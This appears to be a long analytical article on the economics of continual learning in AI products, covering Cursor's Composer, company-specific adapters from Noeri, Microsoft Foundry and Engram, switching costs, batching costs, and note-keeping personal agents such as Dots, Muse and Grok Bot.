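Cursor began by selling access to other companies' models. Cassano compares a model's weights to a storage drive with limited room, and Cursor wanted to use all of it for software engineering in its own editor. A specialised model can match a general one's quality on that work while being smaller and cheaper to run. Cassano said Composer cost about a tenth as much as Anthropic's Opus. DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* found that Composer 2.5 rivalled Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at a fraction of the price.

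The loop adds little to the cost of serving the model, because all users share the same weights. Jackson and colleagues were already exploring versions for particular organisations, which could add more.

Composer 2.5 costs $0.50 per million tokens it reads and $2.50 per million it writes. A long session that reads two million tokens and writes 100,000 would cost $1.25. The same session would cost $7.50 on the faster variant, which is the default. Jackson and colleagues do not report what the live training costs, so these prices show the benefit of a specialised model but not the net return on retraining it every few hours.

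Relying on a competitor also carries the risk of being cut off, which Cursor soon faced. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November, citing past contract disputes with Musk's companies. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived and reversed the decision on 2 December. The new agreement adds protections on how others may use the models' outputs. Developers could have connected OpenAI's models through their own accounts even after a cutoff, but Cursor would have lost control of an important part of its product.

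Even with Composer, Cursor still depended on other companies for a stronger starting model. Composer 2 and 2.5 both started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor could keep training its copy, and it began training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division. Ownership by a model developer also has a commercial drawback, because, as Ehsan points out, programmers liked Cursor partly for seeming neutral between models. On 30 November, SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build, after its own Grok models, though Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, notes that it keeps the agent software that made it popular.

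### Privacy settings and the loop since March

According to ConductAtlas' *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview*, an archived copy of the company's terms, Cursor may store a user's code, prompts and editor actions and train on them if the user turns off a setting called Privacy Mode, but it does not train on the user's data if the setting is on. More than 50% of users have Privacy Mode on, according to Cursor's security page as quoted by a user in the forum thread *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*.

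The loop may therefore get no data from over half of Cursor's users. Firms with valuable code are probably overrepresented in that group, since they have the strongest reason to object to training on it. Composer could get plenty of feedback from small projects and little from systems like a bank's payment software, where mistakes do more harm.

Privacy Mode appears to still be in place after the change of owner. Cursor updated its terms in July and, according to ConductAtlas, added SpaceXAI to the providers whose documentation users should review. In the Cursor forum thread *Privacy and Term of Use of Grok Bot with Cursor account*, yu-iskw asked whether Privacy Mode also covers Grok Bot, a newer SpaceXAI product, and was told that it does for people who use the bot through a Cursor account.

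It is unclear whether the five-hour loop still runs. Cassano described it as active a few weeks after Composer 2 launched in March. Cursor's account of Composer 2.5 covers training in simulation and does not mention live feedback. In July SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, the first model it trained with Cursor, according to *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026). Grok 4.6 followed in August. At its price of $2 per million tokens read and $6 per million written, the same long session would cost $4.60. *Introducing Grok 4.6* (SpaceXAI, 2026) attributes the model's abilities to curated data, examples that Grok 4.5 generated, and reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks. It does not mention live feedback either.

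Cursor may be phasing out Composer. When Cursor (2026) announced in August that the sale was complete, its website listed both Grok and Composer as its models. By November, the models menu on its home page (Cursor, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*) listed only Grok.

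## Models trained on one company's work

Cursor trains one set of weights for all its users. Other suppliers offer to fit an AI system to a single organisation, so that it learns how that organisation approves refunds, screens job applicants or describes its products. Some train company-specific weights, meaning a copy of a model, or an added part of it, that learns from one organisation's work. Others leave the model unchanged and improve the instructions it receives. Either way, the customer hopes for an agent that works like an experienced member of staff. But the customer may find it hard to leave the supplier, and separate weights can cost far more to run than a model that many customers share.

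### Which firms benefit most

A general model's training covers a great deal of accounting, but not the fact that one of the building company's suppliers bills for delivery two weeks late. Much of what makes an employee useful is this kind of company-specific knowledge. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview with the founders of the startup Engram, Dan Biderman gives the example of knowing which colleague should deal with a problem. Few firms write that down in one place. His co-founder, Jessy Lin, adds that two firms may want the same task done in conflicting ways, which makes their habits hard to teach to one shared model.

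Local knowledge pays for itself only if the agent uses it often enough, and the volume needed is lower where wages are higher. In the opening example, serving, testing and expected losses cost the building company $16,000 a year, and learning added $2 of value per invoice. If those costs stay the same, the company breaks even at 8,000 invoices a year. If the $2 comes from saving two minutes of a clerk's time at $60 an hour, a firm with the same costs whose clerks cost $30 an hour would gain only $1 per invoice and would need 16,000 invoices a year to break even.

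The firm also has to be able to tell good work from bad. *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (O'Neill and Partridge, 2026) describes continual learning as "essentially solved" for narrow tasks such as summarising documents or extracting data. The firm knows what a good answer looks like, collects thousands of examples, and can retrain the model when the work changes. A model that acts as an employee is much harder to build. Nobody can list everything an employee will have to do, so the firm can't write tests for all of it. An employee may also have to follow an instruction for years after hearing it once, while most training methods need many examples.

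O'Neill and Partridge also argue that new training does more damage to what a model already knows when the model is broader. A model that handles only insurance claims has little unrelated knowledge to damage. They work for Baseten, which sells a service for running specialised models, so this conclusion suits their employer. The Wikipedia experiment described earlier gives some reason to doubt that the problem is solved even for narrow models, because a model trained with SDFT forgot facts that had not changed while learning ones that had. A company's rules also change a few at a time while the rest stay the same.

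An insurer meets all these conditions if it settles half a million claims a year by its own rules and later sees which payments were wrong. An architect with twelve commissions a year has plenty of local knowledge but repeats too little work to justify the cost of training, and clients take years to find out whether a building works.

### What Noeri, Microsoft and Engram sell

Noeri's software analyzes a firm's data and working methods and then proposes changes, such as a new instruction, a different tool or another model for one step of a job. Wheatley reports that each proposal includes an explanation and that a person reviews it, much as programmers review each other's code. Noeri also advertises agents that train their own models on a customer's work, and it promises to measure quality and cost on the customer's own traffic. Its website gives no results from customers so far.

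The nearest thing to a result is the founders' story of how the company began. Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin were helping a microbiology and immunology team at Stanford spend less on OpenAI's models, and they built a small model that learned how to use OpenAI's older ones. Wheatley reports that, according to Choi, the small model did better than GPT-5 on that team's projects after some tuning. The story covers only one team and includes no scores, and GPT-5 is now more than a year old. But it does show what Noeri hopes to sell, a cheap system that does better than an expensive one on a single customer's work.

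Microsoft has published more detail about Foundry, its platform for building and running agents. *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry* explains the method through an agent that approves business trips. The finance department noticed that the agent had approved a $4,800 trip without a vice-president's consent. The agent's trace, a record of its reasoning and tool use, showed that it had never checked the budget. A developer added a rule about costs, which fixed that case, but the agent then referred every emergency trip to a manager. New wording fixed the emergency cases but broke two others.

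Foundry's optimizer automates this trial and error. A second model, called the reflector, reads the failed traces, diagnoses the failures, and suggests changes to the agent's instructions, skills, tool descriptions or choice of model. The optimizer scores every candidate on the same test cases as the current agent and ranks them. For the travel agent, the top-ranked candidate had a rewritten instruction that sent any trip above $3,000 to a vice-president. Microsoft found that a stronger reflector improved the results more than any other single change, and that the reflector mattered more than the agent's own model. If that holds generally, a firm could run a cheap agent every day and pay for an expensive model only when it needs to diagnose the agent's failures.

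A newer Foundry feature writes skills, which are files of instructions that an agent opens only when a task calls for them. Komma, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning agent skills from production traces*, describe a shop's support agent that was asked to cancel a $33 order four hours after purchase. The agent promised a full refund, although the shop's policy set a $5 fee for cancelling after two hours. The software logged no error, and other traces from that week contained the same mistake. The feature looks for such patterns in a sample of traces and drafts a lesson from each. Because a wrong lesson does more harm than a missing one, every lesson has to quote its trace, and the software discards any quotation it cannot find there.

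On Microsoft's internal benchmarks, which used questions new to the agents, these skills raised agents' scores by an average of 9.2 points, and by 19.9 in the best case. The benchmarks imitate common office tasks and do not come from customers' live work. Many firms have no test of their own, so Foundry can generate a scoring guide for them. The guide pointed in the right direction in 31 of 35 runs, but a firm relying on it would have had poor advice in the other four.

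Firms can also use Foundry to change a model's weights. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) announces a preview of a service in which the customer writes the training procedure and Microsoft runs the processors. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026) reports that customers can use their own data for reinforcement learning on the models that Foundry supports. That suits a firm with its own machine learning engineers, but the building company has none.

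Engram aims to do the training for its customers. It makes adapters for each team from the team's documents and conversations with agents, and it works with Notion, Microsoft and Harvey, whose products hold years of such material. The founders' main selling point is that an agent with this knowledge in its weights doesn't have to keep rereading files. Biderman told Sequoia Capital that a trained model can sometimes answer in 100 tokens what the best general models would need 100,000 tokens to work out. At $2 per million tokens, that would cut the cost of an answer from 20 cents to 0.02 cents. A firm with ten million such questions a year would save about $2 million, but one with 10,000 would save only about $2,000, probably too little to pay for training.

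Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) describes giving models a fixed set of good notes and a carefully written prompt, then using reinforcement learning to train them to use the notes well. Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points across tests in three workspaces. The trained models also beat leading general models that had the same notes, and the gains lasted when the notes changed. This is good evidence that training on a team's material helps, though Engram ran the tests itself. But the team's knowledge stayed in the notes, and the weights mainly encoded skill in using them. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether an adapter can replace the notes, as Biderman's example requires.

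### Why firms approve each change

An agent built on these products learns only as fast as someone approves its changes. Brady states that the optimizer never changes a working agent automatically, and Komma and colleagues leave the developer to decide whether to attach a new skill or return to an earlier version. Cursor could release a checkpoint after automated tests alone, because programmers would soon see most of its mistakes. But an agent that approves refunds or business trips acts on the firm's behalf, and the firm may not find out about a mistake until an audit.

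Tests cannot fully replace this review. Microsoft reports that the reflector sometimes proposes a fix that passes every test but fails on cases the tests left out. Microsoft's *Turn Agent Insights into Improvements* (2026) describes further precautions. The software turns old conversations into scripts for a simulated customer and first replays them on the unchanged agent, since a failure may not recur even if nobody fixes it. It then tries to test each change on different conversations from the ones that suggested it. If a firm has too few conversations for that, the software uses the same ones for both, and the result shows little about how the agent will treat new customers.

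Tests can also do damage, because the agent uses its real tools during them. If the shop tested its support agent on the live payment system, a version that the developer later rejected could already have refunded real orders. Microsoft recommends read-only access or separate test systems. A small firm may not have a test copy of its accounting system, so it would have to pay for one before it could safely let the agent learn.

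On 9 November, Gulf Air put a voice agent and a chat agent into service in an application called Falcon Eye. According to Microsoft, which presents the airline as a success, the airline's team had generated about 10,000 candidate test questions and spent weeks running selections of them, reading traces, and changing instructions and code. Much of that effort went into building reusable tests, but an airline that needs even a few days to check a new version cannot release one every five hours.

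Firms also limit what an agent can do, whatever it has learned. Foundry lets them control which outside addresses an agent may contact. Such a control sits outside the agent, so it is not weakened if the agent learns something wrong. An instruction such as "always check the budget first" gives less protection, because the optimizer can rewrite it.

Microsoft is developing a way to send a fraction of a firm's traffic to a new version and compare it with the old one, as Shopee and Cursor do. This works less well for a single company. The building company handles about 40 invoices on a working day. If it sent 5% of them to a new version, that would be two a day. If the error rate then doubled from one in 20 to one in ten, the company would see about one extra error every two weeks, which it could easily attribute to chance.

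Most firms have barely begun to use these tools. In June 2026 Microsoft's *Agent optimizer overview* advised customers not to use the optimizer for production work. InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* reported in November 2026 that the optimizer and the training options were still in preview, but the part that finds recurring problems had become generally available.

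### What a customer loses by switching

A programmer can now start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, argues that continual learning will end this easy switching. Once a model has improved through months of work with a company, changing supplier will be like dismissing an employee who knows the organisation and training a new one. Patel compares this with cloud computing, where suppliers earn high margins because customers find it slow and expensive to move. AI developers would gain the same protection from competition.

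Suppose the building company's agent has experience worth $20,000 a year, and a new supplier's agent would catch up steadily over 12 months. The company would lose about half of the $20,000 during that year, so switching would cost it about $10,000. The present supplier can therefore charge up to that much more than its rival before switching saves the company money.

The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright modelled this kind of competition in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (2023), which considers firms whose products improve with customers' data. They distinguish learning across users, where one customer's data improves the product for everybody, from learning within users, where it improves the product only for that customer. Learning across users favours the supplier with the most customers, while learning within users creates the switching cost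 that Patel describes, even if the supplier is small.

Hagiu and Wright found that the advantage depends on the shape of the learning curve as well as on how much data a firm holds. If an agent learns nearly everything about the building company's invoices in two months, a rival's agent can do the same, and switching costs the company less than $2,000, compared with $20,000 if catching up takes two years. Suppliers may therefore gain the least power over their customers in narrow, repetitive work, which O'Neill and Partridge argue is the easiest to learn.

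Patel expects firms to see the danger and resist. He thinks suppliers will respond by offering discounts to customers who let the model train on their sessions, and may withhold their best models from those who refuse. Firms with confidential work would find that choice especially hard. He also expects developers to find a way to merge the lessons from many customers' separate weights into one main model, though he concedes this is technically harder. A supplier that managed it would benefit from both kinds of learning in Hagiu and Wright's model.

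Noeri is selling to firms that share this worry. Choi and Guestrin compare reliance on one central AI with hiring "a single consultant who also advises every competitor", and Noeri promises that customers will own whatever they build. But a customer that owns an adapter for a closed model still needs that model's developer to run it, because an adapter works only with the model it was trained on. With an open-weight model, the customer can keep copies of both the model and the adapter and take them to another host. Noeri supports both kinds of model. Engram needs direct access to the weights, which Biderman says is easiest with open models, so Engram's customers should be able to move more freely if their contracts allow it.

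Switching suppliers is even easier when an agent learns through notes. A Foundry skill is a plain file of instructions that another supplier's model can read, although the wording may suit that model less well. If the building company's notes preserved 60% of the value of its agent's experience, switching would cost it $4,000 instead of $10,000.

An employee who leaves takes their memories with them, but a company can keep the invoices, corrections and traces from which its agent learned, and train a replacement on all of them at once. If that costs $3,000, including tests, the current supplier can charge at most about $3,000 extra, however many years the agent has worked there. This works only if the contract lets the customer export the records and use them to train a competitor's model. A firm that wants to keep its bargaining power should therefore care at least as much about who holds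 the records as about who owns the weights.

General models also keep improving, and Biderman expects them to catch up with custom-trained ones on specialised tasks after three to six months. When a much better model appears, the customer has a reason to switch, and the supplier loses its power to charge more. But the customer loses too, since it has to repeat the training or accept that its investment lasted half a year. Engram found that gains survive a change of notes, but did not test whether they survive a change of the underlying model.

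These products are too new for anyone to know how much customers lose by switching. Patel's argument seems strongest where one supplier holds the weights, the underlying model and the records.

### Why separate weights are expensive to run

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch weights from memory and do arithmetic with them, and the fetching takes longer. If 100 people are waiting for their next token from the same model, the chip can fetch the weights once and use them for all 100. The cost per person falls as this batch grows, until the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching.

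Two formulas give the size at which this happens:

**reading time = weights read × bytes per weight ÷ memory speed**

**computing time = batch size × 2 × weights used per token ÷ arithmetic speed**

The 2 stands for the one multiplication and one addition each weight requires. The chip can read and compute at the same time, so each step takes about as long as the slower of the two.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second and perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on one-byte numbers. In the time it takes to read one weight, it can do about 590 operations, enough to use that weight for 295 tokens. A model in which every token uses every weight therefore reaches full efficiency when the chip generates about 295 sequences, or separate pieces of text, at once.

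DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, needs a larger batch. It has 671 billion weights, but most of them belong to separate groups called experts, and each token uses only 37 billion. Different tokens need different experts, so a large batch forces the chips to read nearly all the weights, while each expert works on only a small share of the tokens. The threshold rises in proportion:

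**295 × 671 ÷ 37 ≈ 5,350 sequences**

Patel says the best batch size for such a model is more than 2,400 and cites his interview with Reiner Pope for the reasoning. A threshold of 2,400 would follow from a chip that can use each weight for 300 tokens and a model that uses an eighth of its weights at a time. The figure here is higher because DeepSeek V3 uses about an eighteenth of its weights. The two figures are compatible, since Patel's is a minimum.

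The table applies the formulas to other batch sizes. It assumes that the chips reach their advertised speeds and that tokens are routed to experts at random. The model is too large for one H100, so the times are totals over all the chips that share the work.

| Sequences generated at once | Weights read per step | Chip time per token | Cost compared with a full batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 billion | 11 milliseconds | 295 times |
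| 40 | about 490 billion | 3.6 milliseconds | 97 times |
| 1,000 | 671 billion | 0.20 milliseconds | 5.4 times |
| 2,400 | 671 billion | 0.083 milliseconds | 2.2 times |
| 5,350 | 671 billion | 0.037 milliseconds | 1 |

A lone user pays 295 times the minimum, rather than 5,350 times, because a single token needs only 37 billion weights and the chips don't have to read the rest. Real chips fall well short of their advertised arithmetic speed. If they reach 40% of it, a full batch becomes less efficient, and the lone user pays about 118 times the minimum. This agrees with Patel's estimate that a lone user might lose a factor of 100 or more.

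The formulas leave out the stored state of each conversation, which the chips also have to read and users cannot share. O'Neill and Partridge point out that this state grows with the length of the text and can become larger than the weights. Batching therefore saves less for agents that carry a long history, so the penalty for running them without batching is smaller.

Even so, firms differ greatly. In a company of 10,000 people whose agents each write for a quarter of the working day, about 2,500 sequences run at once, which is enough to use a private copy of DeepSeek V3 fairly efficiently during office hours. The building company could process its 40 invoices together every evening, but those 40 sequences would still use most of the model's experts, and each token would cost nearly 100 times the minimum. The chips would also stand idle for the rest of the day unless somebody else could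 use them.

A model with eight billion weights, all of them used for every token, takes 2.4 milliseconds of chip time per token when serving one user, compared with 11 for DeepSeek V3. But the smaller model still takes about 65 times as much chip time per token as DeepSeek V3 does when serving a full batch. A small firm may therefore pay less for a share of a very large general model than for a much smaller model of its own.

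### How adapters reduce the penalty

An adapter lets customers share most of the weights. Suppose one layer of a model contains a table of 8,000 by 8,000 weights, or 64 million in all. Full training could change every one of them. A common type of adapter leaves the table alone and adds two thin tables, one of 16 by 8,000 and one of 8,000 by 16. If W is the original table, x the layer's input, and A and B the two thin tables, the output becomes

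**y = Wx + B(Ax)**

The thin tables contain 256,000 weights, or 0.4% of the original number. The chip reads W once for the whole batch, then reads each customer's A and B separately.

Suppose an adapter adds 0.5% to the 37 billion weights that DeepSeek V3 uses for each token. Reading these 185 million extra weights takes 0.055 milliseconds. A token in a full batch takes 0.037 milliseconds, so the total for a lone user with an adapter is 0.092 milliseconds. That is about 2.5 times the minimum machine time, compared with 295 times for a private copy of the whole model. Colleagues who use the same adapter at the same time share the time spent reading it, so each person in a team uses less.

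Storage and testing are harder to share. If 5,000 customers each have such an adapter, the adapters take up 925 gigabytes, more than the model itself. The supplier can move idle adapters to cheaper storage, but returning customers then wait a little. Testing costs still rise with every customer. At the $1,250 per round from the opening example, testing all 5,000 adapters once would cost $6.25 million, while Cursor tests a single checkpoint for everybody. If the supplier replaces the shared model, it has to train and test all 5,000 adapters again.

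Patel expects personalised weights to favour large organisations if a company's knowledge requires changes to the full model, but to favour them much less if it fits in an adapter. Engram is betting that adapters can hold a team's habits and priorities. An adapter seems likely to be enough for a claims handler with one kind of task, but this is much less certain for an agent that has to learn a whole job.

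If adapters are enough, the advantage of size shifts from large customers to large suppliers, because a supplier can fill its batches only if many customers use the same underlying model. A small firm that ran its adapter and an open-weight model on its own chips would again face the penalty of being the model's only user. Its bargaining power therefore depends on whether several hosts offer the same open model at scale.

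## Personal agents that run all day and learn by keeping notes

A household has even less reason than a small firm to pay for its own model weights. Notes are far cheaper because all customers can share one model while the supplier stores separate notes for each. Personal agents, which handle errands such as email and shopping and keep working between conversations, became a mass-market product in 2026. The main expense turned out to be running them all day.

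### From OpenClaw to Dots

OpenClaw was the first of these agents to become popular. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published it as free software in late 2025, and it spread quickly in January 2026. A user installs it on a computer, connects it to a language model and sends it requests through a messaging app such as WhatsApp. It also runs at regular intervals to check whether anything needs doing. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and by autumn several large companies had their own agents. David Gerard's *Elon Musk admite que o Grok Bot custa caro demais para operar* (2026) describes SpaceX's Grok Bot, launched in August, as Musk's answer to OpenClaw.

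Meta released Muse on 8 September. A user might ask it to write and send an email or to find a good price for something (Schenck, *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*, 2026). Muse plans the work and carries it out once the user has authorised it. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). Some of them may have tried it only once, so the number of regular users could be much lower.

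OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, which it sells as part of ChatGPT. At first only subscribers paying $100 a month could use them. On 2 December OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a shop has cut the price of a television by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. The Dot checks the shop's price-match policy and requests a refund once the user approves. The refund would cover 15 months of the cheaper subscription, though few people would be owed one like it every year. Other examples are watching for flats within a budget and rearranging volunteers' shifts when two clash.

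Most information about users comes from the suppliers. Grok Bot had 800,000 paid weekly users in October, twice as many as in September, according to *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026). SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told analysts that businesses were the fastest-growing group and used it for IT, sales, marketing and engineering. Grok Bot can also process invoices, so the building company could try it for the price of a subscription. Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, told reporters that people use Dots to read and answer email and to find and book tickets (Forlini, 2026, *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*).

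The data is better for Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, most of them OpenAI employees, reports that its active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest among people who were not software developers. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share who had given it at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. And 26.6% used skills, the files of instructions described in the previous section, so they already rely on written lessons, although other people may have written some of them. Most people use Codex for work, so these figures are at best a rough guide to what people want at home.

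### How an agent remembers a trip

OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory has developed since 2024. The first version saved a note only when the user gave a strong cue, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". In 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reviews past conversations and picks out what is worth keeping. The 2026 version relies much more on this process and runs it more efficiently. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* adds that the memory can also draw on stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region.

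In an example from OpenAI, a user asks ChatGPT for help planning a few free days after a work trip to Singapore. ChatGPT has notes from earlier conversations that the user photographs wildlife, needs strong air conditioning to sleep and prefers a quiet dinner to a crowded bar. The software places the relevant notes in the context window along with the request. The model then suggests a bird park and a night safari, plans outdoor walks for the morning, when it is cooler, and warns the user to check the hotel's air conditioning. Without the notes, it suggests the usual sights.

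The notes also have to change as time passes. When the trip ends, dreaming rewrites "You're going to Singapore in July" as "You went to Singapore in July 2026". In OpenAI's example of what happens without this update, a user who is back home in California asks where to get takeaway food that evening, and ChatGPT lists all-night restaurants in Singapore. This mistake wastes a minute of the user's time when a chatbot makes it, but an agent that can spend money might order a meal from one of those restaurants.

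Meta's press release, carried in WebWire's *Introducing Muse*, promises that Muse also learns from conversations and reflects on what matters to the user. OpenClaw stores its notes as plain text files on the user's computer, where the user can open, correct or delete them. ChatGPT instead offers a summary page where users can correct details or tell it not to raise a subject. But OpenAI admits that users cannot see everything in the memory, according to the headline of Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*. Notes are easier to inspect than weights only if the supplier lets people see the notes.

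### Whether notes are enough

Patel thinks notes will never produce an AI that can do a whole job as well as a person. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* he imagines a series of students who have never played the saxophone. Each reads the notes left by earlier students, tries to play, adds what she learned and leaves. Patel argues that however many students contribute, no text could let a new one play well at the first attempt, because at some point the experience has to go into the player's brain. He expects the same to be true of many skills that AIs will need at work.

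Nathan Lambert answered an earlier version of this argument in 2025 in his newsletter, Interconnects. Patel had complained that after he had spent more than a hundred hours building small AI tools for his podcast, the models were still mediocre at tasks such as tidying transcripts, and he could not improve them through feedback as he could an employee. Lambert replied that nobody had yet given a model all the information that such an employee has. By GPT-5 Pro's estimate, everything published on Interconnects came to only about 500,000 tokens, which some models could already read at once. Lambert expected longer contexts, better retrieval and stronger models to produce something users could not distinguish from continual learning, even if it worked quite differently from human learning.

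HunterJay, in *Prosaic Continual Learning*, works out how this might be done. After each task, the agent writes two kinds of text. Short memories, such as "this company prefers German", stay in the context window permanently. Detailed documentation goes on disk, and the agent looks it up when it needs to. Suppose the context window holds a million tokens, a task needs half of them, and the agent does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of memories after each. The space lasts for

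**(1,000,000 − 500,000) ÷ (10 × 1,000) = 50 days**

HunterJay expects that by then the developer will have released a better model, which can take over the old memories and compress them. The figures are deliberately pessimistic. An agent that added only 1,000 tokens a day could run for 500 days. People have to move lessons into long-term memory because their working memory holds only about ten items, but a model that can fit several books in its context window has less need to do so.

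The two sides are partly arguing about different things. HunterJay separates the information an agent needs from its general ability and accepts that notes supply only the information. Ability improves when the next model arrives. The saxophone students lack ability, but the invoice agent that rejects a delivery charge lacks a fact that one sentence can supply. A personal agent also mostly lacks facts, such as a budget, a food allergy or the date a phone contract ends. Some errands, though, need both information and ability. The agent can learn from a note that the internet provider gives discounts to customers who threaten to leave, but it may need practice to judge when to stop bargaining.

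Patel's example also makes the task look harder than it usually is, because the students start from nothing, whereas a language model has already trained on a vast amount of human writing. HunterJay also objects that a month of one person's work is probably too little data to teach a model anything new through training. Pooling many users' sessions would provide more data, but it would teach the model what those users have in common rather than how one of them likes things done.

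Researchers could settle much of this by giving three copies of one model the same job for several months. One copy would keep notes and another would update its weights, at the same total cost, while the third would start afresh each day. The researchers would then test all three on new tasks from that job, including some that require skills that are hard to put into words. If the copy that kept notes stopped improving while the retrained copy continued to improve, Patel would be right about that job. If the difference was small, or shrank with each new generation of models, Lambert and HunterJay would be right.

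The comparison of eight methods on Qwen3-8B described earlier comes closest to testing this argument, but neither written instructions nor weight training was consistently better. It also used a small model with little experience of each subject, while the argument is about large models with months of experience.

In OpenAI's own tests, memory systems are improving about as fast as Lambert predicted. Between 2025 and 2026, ChatGPT's score rose from 67.9% to 82.8% for recalling facts, from 55.3% to 71.3% for following preferences, and from 52.2% to 75.1% for accuracy over long periods, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. These tests measure whether the model remembers and applies what it has heard, so they provide little evidence about skills learned through practice, such as playing the saxophone. Even in 2026, ChatGPT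 failed to follow preferences in more than a quarter of tests.

Combining the two methods may work better than using either alone. HunterJay suggests training models to keep better notes. A model would finish a task and write its notes, and new copies would use them on further tasks. The reward would depend on how well all the copies did, minus a small penalty for long notes. About 89% of the later tasks would be similar to the first, 10% would be unrelated and 1% identical. The unrelated tasks would teach the model to ignore notes that don't apply, something some models do badly. HunterJay had not tried this, but Engram's gains from training models to use a team's notes suggest it could work. A supplier with millions of users could train that skill once for everyone, avoiding the batching penalty, and keep the facts about each customer in text.

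For household errands, notes can probably hold most of what an agent needs to learn. The case for changing an agent's weights is stronger in jobs where skilled workers could not explain how they do the work.

### What it costs to leave an agent running

The cost of running a personal agent depends mainly on how often it wakes and how much it reads each time:

**monthly cost = (tokens read per hour × reading price + tokens written per hour × writing price) × hours**

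Suppose an agent wakes every 15 minutes, reads 20,000 tokens of instructions, notes and new messages, and writes 500 tokens about what to do next. In an hour it reads 80,000 tokens and writes 2,000. At Grok 4.6's prices of $2 per million tokens read and $6 per million written, that costs 17.2 cents an hour, or about $124 over a 30-day month. The table compares this with two other invented patterns at the same prices.

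| Pattern of use | Tokens read per hour | Tokens written per hour | Cost per hour | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks once an hour | 20,000 | 500 | $0.043 | $31 |
| Checks every 15 minutes | 80,000 | 2,000 | $0.172 | $124 |
| Works without a break | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | $2.30 | $1,656 |

Even an agent that checks only once an hour costs more than a $20 subscription, before counting any errands. The table uses the prices that outside developers pay, so a company running its own model presumably spends less. Suppliers can also save money when the agent rereads unchanged text. But the table leaves out the cost of the cloud computer that comes with each Dot.

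An agent that learns by keeping notes costs more to run as the notes accumulate. In HunterJay's example, the memories reach 500,000 tokens by the fiftieth day. Reading them once per task would then cost $1, or $10 a day for ten tasks, compared with two cents per task with one day's memories. Keeping a tenth as much would cut the reading cost to a tenth, so good summaries matter for cost as well as accuracy. OpenAI had to cut the computing needed for dreaming to about a fifth before it could offer the new memory to free users.

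Under a flat subscription, the supplier bears these costs while the user gets the added value. A user whose agent has learned to deal with the internet provider will probably give it more to do, but the supplier earns nothing extra. Musk told analysts in October that people were using Grok Bot more each week. A company that charged by the task would earn more from that growth. At the start of November, Musk wrote that the cost of serving Grok Bot had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue".

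### How suppliers limited use

Anthropic had already met this problem with OpenClaw. Many people ran it on Claude through a flat monthly subscription until April 2026, when Anthropic stopped allowing this. They could still run OpenClaw on Claude, but they had to pay for what they used. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said Anthropic had not designed its subscriptions for the way such tools use the model.

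SpaceX instead cut how much its subscribers could use Grok Bot. Musk made his remark about costs in reply to a customer whose allowance had run out four days early, and some users called the cuts an "indirect rug pull", according to TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026). SpaceX has a particular reason to ration, because it rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google and cannot rent out the chips that serve Grok Bot. According to Osmonbekov, Musk wants to divide capacity equally between SpaceX's own products and its tenants, but thinks Grok Bot may use most of what SpaceX keeps for AI.

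Sam Altman told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that OpenAI first offered Dots to its highest-paying subscribers because Dots need a lot of computing and a small release would show how people used them. In November OpenAI began sending easier tasks to a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Terra, instead of running everything on GPT-6 Astra. Two weeks before the wider release it added GPT-6.2 Sol, which costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks in *LifeVal*, OpenAI's test of chores such as finding childcare and filling in government forms. At a seventh of the cost, the $124 bill in the table would fall to about $18, just under the price of the cheaper subscription.

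The lower price doesn't prove that Dots cover their costs. OpenAI is competing with Muse for users, and Forlini cites a report in The Information that the company expects to burn $45 billion this year. It has also been reluctant to limit its best customers' usage. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that it doubled the Codex allowance on two of its Pro plans on 29 October and cancelled a reduction it had announced for a third.

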